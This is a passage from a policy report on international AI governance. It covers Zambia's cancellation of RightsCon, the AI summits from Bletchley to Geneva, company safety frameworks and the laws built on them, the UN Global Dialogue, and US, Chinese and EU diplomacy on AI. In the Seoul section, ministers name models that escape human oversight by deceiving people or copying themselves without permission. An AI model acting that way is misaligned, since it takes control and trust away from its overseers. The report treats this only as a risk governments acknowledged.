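Zambia gave different reasons. The ministry's letter asked for "comprehensive disclosure" of the discussion themes, so that the conference would be in "full alignment with Zambia's national values". According to Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026), the technology minister had earlier cited security clearances that some speakers still needed. A month later Thabo Kawana, the senior official at the information ministry, conceded in written answers to the journalist Janet Heard that "diplomatic sensitivities" had played a part, but he denied that Zambia had acted under external pressure (Heard, *RightsCon*, 2026).

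China had leverage over Zambia. Hendrix (2026) notes in *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires ‘Full Alignment’ With 'National Values'* that China had donated $30 million towards building the conference centre. In April Zambia had also announced a $1.5 billion power deal with a Chinese state company. But Access Now's evidence is second-hand, based on what Zambian officials told the organisers, and nobody has published a Chinese demand. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters (Satter, 2026).

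Sishuwa Sishuwa, a Zambian historian, called the Chinese explanation an excuse. Three months before a general election, parliament was due to consider about 70 bills, some of them repressive, in the building next to the conference. The government had good reason not to want thousands of human rights campaigners there. Anglia Ruskin University's *The Zambian government shut the room* adds that the programme included sessions on LGBTQ+ and reproductive rights, which are contentious in Zambia.

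Zambia had hosted another digital-rights conference, the Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum, in 2025 with government support. Gbenga Sesan, whose Paradigm Initiative works on digital rights across Africa, pointed out that it included sessions on lesbian, bisexual and transgender issues. Those topics alone were therefore probably not enough to stop RightsCon. Sesan thought the difference was that the forum posed no threat to China, but the forum also took place a year before the election, so the comparison doesn't rule out Sishuwa's account. In *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*, a November policy brief, Li (2026) treats Chinese pressure and domestic politics as joint causes. That seems the most likely answer, with China's objection deciding the timing and the election making it easier for the government to give way.

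The cancellation had little to do with the failings that Goldsmith and Pozen identified. The host government, probably under pressure from a creditor and investor, decided that the conference mattered less than that relationship. In July, after more than 1,400 people had answered a survey about what to do next, RightsCon (2026) announced a 24-hour online summit as the first of several replacement events for the rest of the year.

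## What have the AI summits achieved?

Governments have held four summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. Each host invited officials, company executives and some campaigners, sought foreign press coverage, and asked other governments to endorse a declaration. The most useful results have been the government institutes that test AI models and the safety frameworks that AI developers now publish, which describe the dangers each developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Since 2024, the declarations have gained more signatures but committed governments to less on safety.

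| Summit | Host's frame | Main texts | Who endorsed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Safety | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| | | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| | | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, with more added by February 2025 |
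| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Action | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Innovation and trust | To come | To come |

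### Bletchley and Seoul: agreeing on a danger

Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. The delegates met at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues had broken German codes in the Second World War. The setting served Britain much as the Berlin Wall had served Google in 2009. The guest list was short and by invitation only, but Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, reached a wider audience by interviewing Elon Musk on stage as the summit closed, in a conversation carried on Musk's platform X.

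In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration set no deadlines and required no specific action. Its value was that the United States and China had signed the same description of the danger.

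A smaller group met on the second day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that backed joint work on testing models. China is not on the list. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Over its two days, the Bletchley summit combined the approaches of two conferences held in 2011. The British had invited rival governments to London, which led to a chair's summary, and the Dutch had invited like-minded governments to The Hague, which led to a coalition.

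Britain and South Korea ran the second summit together. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects its texts, which contain the most specific account of AI risk that any of the summits has produced. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two severe dangers: models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

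The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, although governments had set themselves a deadline for work on them nine months earlier. Companies had made a similar promise in Seoul, and many kept at least the first part of it.

### Paris: a change of subject and two refusals

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. The English text of its statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and the needs of developing countries. Nine governments founded a platform to fund AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment as well as agreement, and used the week of the summit to announce 109 billion euros of planned AI spending in France.

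The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made in Seoul, and used the word "risks" once, about the integrity of information. A footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI approved of the move away from "AI safety" as the main concern, although, as their title suggests, they were disappointed in the summit.

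The United States did not sign. Its vice-president, JD Vance, spoke for about fifteen minutes and left before Macron's closing address. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and he put innovation ahead of regulation and international accords.

Britain's refusal was harder to explain, because Britain had started the series. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but had wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on the "harder questions" of national security. Britain did sign the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle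 of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who found it hard to pinpoint anything in the text that the government disagreed with.

Britain may not have wanted to sign without the United States, but nothing the government published confirms this. The official reason has some support, since Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit, which shows it was shifting its attention towards security at the time. Either way, the government evidently thought it owed critics at home and abroad an explanation, as the United States had over landmines. Four other Bletchley countries are also missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

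### New Delhi: ninety countries and no risks

India aimed to make AI cheaper and easier to get for poorer countries, under the slogan "AI for All" (NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026)). It also ran by far the largest public event of the series. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported more than 500,000 visitors. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, celebrated a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who took a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours, a figure that measures only attention. Most of this publicity targeted Indians, especially students, so it was closer to a domestic campaign than to public diplomacy.

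The number of endorsements rose after the summit ended. Indian officials announced 88 on 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had since joined. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

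Ninety countries are almost half of the UN's members, well past the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to tip, and they include the two countries that lead in AI. But the signatories set almost no expectations for how governments or companies should behave. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, which never mentions "risk", "safety" or "human rights". The signatories say they will work together "while respecting national sovereignty", a principle that China has promoted for the internet for fifteen years, although India and many other countries also value it for their own reasons.

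Of the 28 countries that accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not repeat that view. The 26 may still hold it, since no country withdrew from the declaration, but they either no longer thought it necessary to repeat it or could not agree to. The United States had returned to the summit series, and the New Delhi text was close to the emphasis on opportunity that Vance had asked for in Paris.

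### Geneva: the next host

The Swiss government first announced in June 2025 that it intended to host an AI summit in 2027 (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). President Guy Parmelin confirmed the plan in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates is to host the next summit in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of the summit.

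Safety is therefore back on the agenda, though probably not to produce new rules. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is helping to organise the summit, welcomed international governance of AI provided it was "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)).

A different government hosts each summit and chooses its own framing, and the series has no permanent secretariat. This helps to explain why the thresholds planned in Seoul disappeared. When the host changed, nobody was responsible for following up on them with ministers.

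### The Seoul promise, step by step

The companies' promises in Seoul went further than anything the governments agreed. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, South Korea's Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu.ai, although the Chinese government signed nothing in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. The framework was to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable, describe the safeguards for staying below them, and explain what the company would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

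The table follows this promise along the six steps from attention to changed conduct.

| Step | What happened | How much the summits contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28 governments acknowledged severe risks in 2023 | A good deal, though the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had already alarmed many of them |
| Framing | Officials adopted the companies' and evaluators' language of "frontier" models and thresholds | A good deal |
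| Public commitment | 16 companies signed in Seoul, and others followed | Almost everything |
| Peer pressure | Researchers scored the frameworks, and politicians cited the commitments against a company | Some, because the summit supplied the text and the deadline |
| Adoption by an institution | California, New York and the EU wrote similar requirements into their rules | Some, and hard to separate from other causes |
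| Changed conduct | Companies published frameworks, and a few tightened safeguards under them | A good deal for publication, little for safeguards |

The idea predates the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, when METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, was also promoting the approach. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit began. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares only three policies, all of which already set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short.

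British diplomacy probably had some effect even on the early company safety policies. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), officials had encouraged companies to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit. Several did so in the week before it (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*), though Anthropic had already published its policy by then.

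The Seoul summit spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks from three developers to about a dozen, including several that had shown little interest in the subject before. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks between 3 and 11 February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, which was the deadline. It is hard to believe that all four would have finished at almost the same time without that deadline.

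### From promise to law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice finished in July 2025 describes the framework they can use to show compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

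*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes companies' safety frameworks as a source and point of reference for legislation. This is a reasonable account of how the rules took their present form, since legislators could require what leading companies were already doing, which made the requirement easier to meet and harder to oppose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) expects a similar step in technical standards, and compares the frameworks with existing standards so that bodies writing new ones can draw on both.

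But legislators had their own reasons to act. EU governments and the European Parliament agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, a California senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol. The governor vetoed it that September. California and the EU would probably have regulated these models without the summit, but they would have had fewer examples to work from without the companies' frameworks.

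Safety frameworks took two years to become a legal duty, from Anthropic's in 2023 to the signing of California's SB 53 in 2025. Transparency reports, their nearest equivalent in the internet-freedom campaign, took twelve years, from Google's first map of government requests in 2010 to an EU law in 2022. Part of the reason is that governments were already alarmed about AI, whereas few of them in 2010 wanted companies to publish more about government demands.

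### Do the companies keep the promise?

Publication is the easiest commitment to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers twelve developers, but sixteen companies signed in Seoul alone. Unless the paper left out some published frameworks, at least four signatories had still not published one well after the deadline.

The evaluators judged each framework against 65 criteria for identifying, assessing, reducing and governing risk, making 780 judgements in all. Every company scored below 50%. Few set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or stated clearly when they would stop developing a model, though thresholds were central to their promises. Low scores were likely because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, but the scores still show how much a company can leave out of its framework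 while claiming to have kept its promises.

The most important test of a framework is whether it changes what a company does with a model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people make biological weapons. This was a change of conduct, but it followed from a policy Anthropic had adopted before Seoul. A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its framework to allow looser requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Seoul text permits such revisions if the company explains them.

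Outsiders have begun to use the Seoul commitments to criticize companies. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, in an open letter, of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of safety tests. The British and South Korean governments, which had announced the commitments, set up no procedure for judging such accusations, just as the Freedom Online Coalition had none when outsiders doubted its members. US state and EU officials can now judge accusations against the largest developers, but only about conduct that their own laws cover.

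### Mueller's verdict and the case for institutions

Milton Mueller, a political scientist at Georgia Tech who directs the Internet Governance Project, called the Paris summit "another expensive, flashy failure of multilateral global governance". He traced the summits to an "AI panic" in 2023 and thought Paris marked the end of liberal democracies' attempt to govern AI together. He argued that governments had stopped treating AI as a common threat and started treating it as a strategic technology, for which each needed its own chips, data and models. He expected more of them to abandon the collective effort now that the United States had done so.

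The weakest criticism of the summits is that they are expensive. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the 2027 Geneva summit should cost about six million Swiss francs and that sponsors are to have no influence on it. That cost is small for a government and tiny compared with what the AI industry spends.

Mueller was largely right about governments' behaviour. The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi despite his forecast of defections, but the content of what they signed is much more consistent with that forecast. Mueller does not much regret the failure he describes, because he thinks the fear of AI was exaggerated. A reader who takes the risks seriously can accept his account of the diplomacy and still conclude that the failure matters.

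The first two summits helped create government bodies that test AI models. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at or around the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed. In Seoul, ten governments and the EU said they aimed to link these institutes, which formed an international network in November 2024. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release, and later OpenAI's o1. Companies and governments had agreed in principle at Bletchley to work together on testing, and their doing so within a year is the most direct change in conduct to follow from any of the summits.

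The other product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and ministers in Seoul welcomed the interim version. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. It is hard to show that the report has changed any government's policy, but it gives officials in countries without their own experts a common account of the evidence, and it has continued to appear as the focus of the summits has changed.

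The British and American AI safety institutes might have been created without the Bletchley summit. Britain had set up a task force on frontier AI months earlier and turned it into its institute, and the American announcement came in the same week as a presidential order on AI. The summit gave both governments a deadline and a foreign audience. The institutes also depend on governments whose priorities can change. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" as Britain had already done. Both bodies continued to test models, so the new names changed their public message more than their work.

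### The first UN Global Dialogue

Unlike the AI summits, where hosts choose the guests, the UN General Assembly gives every member state a seat. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create two AI bodies: a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is to discuss that evidence.

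The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a meeting in New York five months before the first Dialogue. Participants did not expect final answers from the Dialogue but thought its credibility would depend on concrete results, however small. More than 40 countries had joined the early consultations. Developing countries worried that complicated rules would shut out their small firms, and that a few countries would shape AI while the rest could only use it. Participants noted that only about 2 per cent of AI research comes from Africa, but took it as a good sign that nearly half of the Panel's members come from developing regions.

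The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Governments, companies, journalists, academics and civil society held their discussions in the same room, whereas governments usually meet separately. Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), who took part, called this an important step that still needed strengthening. In ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he said he was struck by how far leaders agreed that AI should be centred on people and subject to the rule of law. He added that the AI systems now in wide use do not fit that description, and that governments and companies were closing the gap too slowly.

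Agreement on principles at that level is easy to reach, as Google found in Berlin. The Dialogue produced no binding rules and was not meant to. The next Dialogue is to take place in New York in 2027. A specialist from the engineering association IEEE said that a treaty before then would be "difficult" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

Smaller states complained mainly about power. At the AI for Good summit, a separate UN event in Geneva the same week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible", and that governments could never build the UN today. Her reply was candid but did not address the question. A seat in the Dialogue lets a small country speak, but the models,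 chips and data centres remain in a handful of states.

Campaigners were most critical of the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecoms agency launched after the Dialogue. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety at the London School of Economics, signed a letter of protest and argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear about harm. Access Now planned a counter-event called "Not AI for Good". Giulio Coppi, its humanitarian officer, said that experts had warned of humanitarian risks at the Dialogue, whereas the industry had defined what "good" meant at the AI for Good summit.

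Rösti also spoke at the Dialogue for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some forty governments that his country chairs. He asked for genuinely multistakeholder processes, with the UN setting the example, and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). Two days later he made his remark about "minimal" governance. A government can consistently want campaigners to take part and also want few rules, but campaigners who come to Geneva next June to win rules may be disappointed.

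### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to make safety the focus again. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

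The G20 is a better place than an open summit to win over the states that matter, because its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, and an agreement there doesn't need ninety signatures. The proposal is also more specific than the New Delhi text. "Human control" is vague enough for any government to accept, but a critic could check whether incidents were disclosed and independent checks carried out.

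Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was clear in its ambition to legislate. A parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September 2026, but there is still no bill. Britain will therefore be asking other governments to accept independent checks that it does not yet require at home. France had a similar problem in 2010, when it planned to host a conference on internet freedom although its own Hadopi law threatened to cut off people's internet access.

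The G20 normally works by consensus, so any member can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Sentences on disclosure and independent checks are most at risk, because a government could be caught breaking those promises.

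## How do rival governments promote their own rules for AI?

The United States, China and the European Union promote different views abroad of who should set the rules for AI. American officials present AI as a race that allies can win by buying American technology and regulating it lightly. Chinese officials present it as a means of development that rich countries are keeping to themselves. European officials present it as a powerful product that people will trust only if the law controls it, and the EU can enforce its rules on anyone who sells there. So far, these efforts have mostly produced sales, signatures and legal compliance. There is little sign that other governments have adopted any of these views, and the states with the most bargaining power have accepted offers from several sides.

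| | Message | Main audience | Instruments | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Use American AI and avoid rules that hold it back | Allied governments and European publics | Chip exports, lobbying by diplomats, grants, exchanges | 33 approved export groups and a 35-country statement, but more European distrust |
| China | Every country has a right to AI, and each state should govern it at home | Developing countries | UN resolutions, the Shanghai conference, training, free models | 29 signatures on a new organisation that has few stated duties |
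| European Union | AI must be safe and respect rights | Companies and foreign legislators | Access to a market of about 450 million people | Binding rules, some of them delayed, and some imitation abroad |

### The American AI stack

A "stack" is the industry's term for the layers of technology behind an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and finished applications. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole American stack. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), describes packages for allies and partners, with applications for fields such as health care, education and farming. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), has the wider aim of getting American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide along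 with the products.

Washington would supply the technology first and expect the rules to come with it, whereas norm-building usually starts with persuading a government to accept a rule and hoping that its conduct follows. For example, a hospital system built on American cloud services already works to American security standards, and a ministry that later wanted different ones would have to pay for the change. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026) quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan stating the aim in New Delhi in February 2026: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

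Companies have been eager to join the US AI export programme. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that it had drawn three times as many applications as officials expected, though officials warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff. In November, Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had picked 33 groups of companies for priority export reviews. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses instead of "AI" in many of its announcements. The same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described a deal that cleared the way for exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to that country.

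Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. Gulf governments were already negotiating for American chips before Trump signed the order, so their purchases are weak evidence of the programme's effect. The purchases also don't show how these governments will regulate AI, since a country can buy every layer of the stack and still write its own AI law.

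The State Department launched a parallel effort, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its second summit, held in Washington in June. Ten more partners joined, including Germany and the EU, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Experts at a forum the following month wondered what the initiative had to offer without a public plan, and criticised its funding as small for its ambitions.

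### "AI with a Western soul"

Sarah Rogers, a lawyer who has argued free-speech cases, became under secretary of state for public diplomacy in October 2025. At her first confirmation hearing, Rogers (2025) called public diplomacy "the soul of soft power". She told senators in July 2026 that she had more than 5,000 staff and a budget of about $1 billion.

Rogers set out her view of AI at a summit held by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and published the recording as Rogers and Boyle's *Sarah Rogers* (2026). She and her interviewer, Katherine Boyle, compared AI with the printing press and the internet and thought it might matter more than either. Rogers treated AI as a platform for global influence, warned of censorship and overregulation, and stressed the importance of "AI with a Western soul".

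The reasoning starts from a sound premise, that people increasingly learn about the world by asking a model whose developer decides what it will discuss. Basu, who disagrees with the administration's policy, similarly argues that a Chinese company's model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it. If models carry values, a government has reason to care whose models foreigners use.

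Rogers's conclusion about regulation does not follow so easily. A European law requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities does not make their models less likely to discuss Tiananmen Square. Her stronger argument concerns "extraterritorial enforcement of censorship laws". A company with one set of rules for all its users may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, so a speech law passed in Brussels or London could limit what Americans read. That can happen, but the argument does not apply to rules on testing or data storage.

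In *Written Testimony of Sarah B. Rogers* (2026), Rogers told a House committee that the Fulbright exchange programme had introduced participants to American AI products and supported the adoption of those products worldwide. The State Department also teaches English to mining engineers in countries where American companies operate. Exchanges have always served American interests, but foreign students could once discover American culture without a sales pitch. Nye thought public diplomacy depended on credibility, and using a scholarship for marketing puts some of that credibility at risk.

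### How "freedom" changed sides

The offenders Hillary Clinton named in her 2010 speech were all authoritarian governments, whereas Rogers's Digital Freedom team concentrates on allies. To Vima's *US to fund free speech initiatives across Europe, official says* reported that in Budapest in February 2026, Rogers announced grants for free speech in "Western allied democracies". Google had held its conference for activists in the same city in 2010.

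DZRH News' *US to fund free speech initiatives in Europe, Trump official says* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, says Washington objects that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act stifle speech, particularly criticism of immigration policy, and burden American technology companies. The laws' supporters reply that they target hatred and disinformation. Fox News' *Trump's full court press against Orwellian European censorship intensifies* quotes the State Department's slogan, "Censorship is not freedom", which would also have fit Clinton's criticism of Beijing.

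U.S. officials then extended the word from speech to commerce. CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a cable of 18 February in which the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats to oppose laws that keep citizens' data inside a country. Rubio argued that such laws raise costs, limit AI services and "enable censorship". The cable cited the EU's privacy regulation as an example of a needless burden. In April Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said in Brussels that scrapping the Digital Markets Act would solve "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026). That act is a competition law with very little bearing on speech. It restricts how companies like Google and Meta combine users' data and favour their own products.

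The methods of the earlier internet-freedom campaign are now being adapted for Europe. In 2010, people taught activists from closed countries to get round censors. Reuters has reported plans for an American website to help Europeans get round blocks on material such as alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Most of the countries where these users live belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, which the United States has left.

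The European laws can fairly be criticized, since fear of large fines can lead platforms to delete lawful posts along with illegal ones. But Europeans can challenge these laws in court and vote out the governments that passed them, which Iranians cannot do. Anja Bechmann, who directs a centre for digital research at Aarhus University, told the German broadcaster DW that Washington was using the issue to create and escalate conflict instead of negotiating. The older meaning of internet freedom also survives. *Statement of Sarah Rogers* (2026), given to the Senate, describes students in Turkmenistan using an uncensored internet at the American Center there, an example that would have fitted Clinton's speech.

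### The kill switch and the Hoover meeting

The administration damaged its own sales pitch on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, but Asian executives had already used the disruption to advertise their own products. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technology. Some countries that had joined Pax Silica sought assurances about future access.

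Rubio responded on 16 July with a cable of talking points for diplomats worldwide, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Diplomats were to deny that any kill switch existed, describe home-grown rivals as a waste of money, and promise that American firms could build AI infrastructure for other countries: "They build it. It's yours." Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the security reasons for the ban, but thought an administration that uses tariffs and sanctions against its friends would struggle to persuade other countries. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argued that Washington cannot promise allies it will never cut them off, but could publish clear rules for when it would and later put them into law.

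American policy has the same tension even when it runs smoothly. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department restated its commitment to worldwide adoption of American technology while introducing a rule against using foreign data centres to evade its restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). The rule may be wise, but each new restriction reminds buyers that Washington keeps some control over what they have bought.

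Five days after Rubio's July cable, the State Department and Stanford University's Hoover Institution brought 47 foreign technology policymakers and diplomats together with American officials and policy staff from leading AI companies. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), they discussed how law could support innovation and how AI could help protect people, especially children. Speakers warned against broad rules written in haste, and one argued that compulsory risk assessments and audits hurt small firms far more than large ones. Industry panellists described the costs and security risks of laws that keep data at home, and one speaker counted 300 new ones in one year. Other speakers presented practical work, including Lantern, a programme in which companies share signs of child abuse, which had led to more than 350,000 enforcement actions in three years.

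This was an old kind of public diplomacy, closer to Google's 2010 conference than to the AI summits. The guests were officials who write rules, companies supplied much of the expertise, and the message was to avoid "blanket restrictions". The advice to keep rules narrow may well be good, but the meeting produced no text or commitment, and nobody has yet traced a change in a foreign law to it.

### China's offer to developing countries

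Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure scheme and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the text, China says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. It also opposes technological barriers and exclusive groups, a clear reference to American controls on chip exports. China calls on companies to respect the laws and sovereignty of countries where they sell AI, and calls for developing countries to have a larger voice.

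Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, thinks China's AI strategy comes from its experience with the internet. In the 1990s Chinese officials had to live with an open internet that American diplomats had promoted. They built their own system of censorship, which few countries copied at first. Then Chinese companies sold networks and surveillance equipment abroad, often more cheaply than Western rivals. Huawei's place in many countries' infrastructure gave Beijing influence over technical standards, but not over the principles that governments and campaigners cited in their debates. With AI, Beijing is trying to supply both the principles and the equipment. Basu compares this with how the United States shaped the early internet to suit its values and its companies.

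Basu infers these lessons from China's behaviour and quotes no Chinese official describing them, but the behaviour is consistent with them. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI, development and sovereignty. Some eighty countries and UN bodies belong to a "Group of Friends" on building AI skills, which China chairs jointly with Zambia, which stopped RightsCon this spring. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan in Shanghai, with the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

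Li made the proposal at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair with diplomacy. Organizers promised more than 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 product launches at the 2026 conference, held from 17 to 20 July. Officials there presented AI projects from more than 20 countries. A minister with a budget to spend will find these more persuasive than a speech on principles. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up WAICO.

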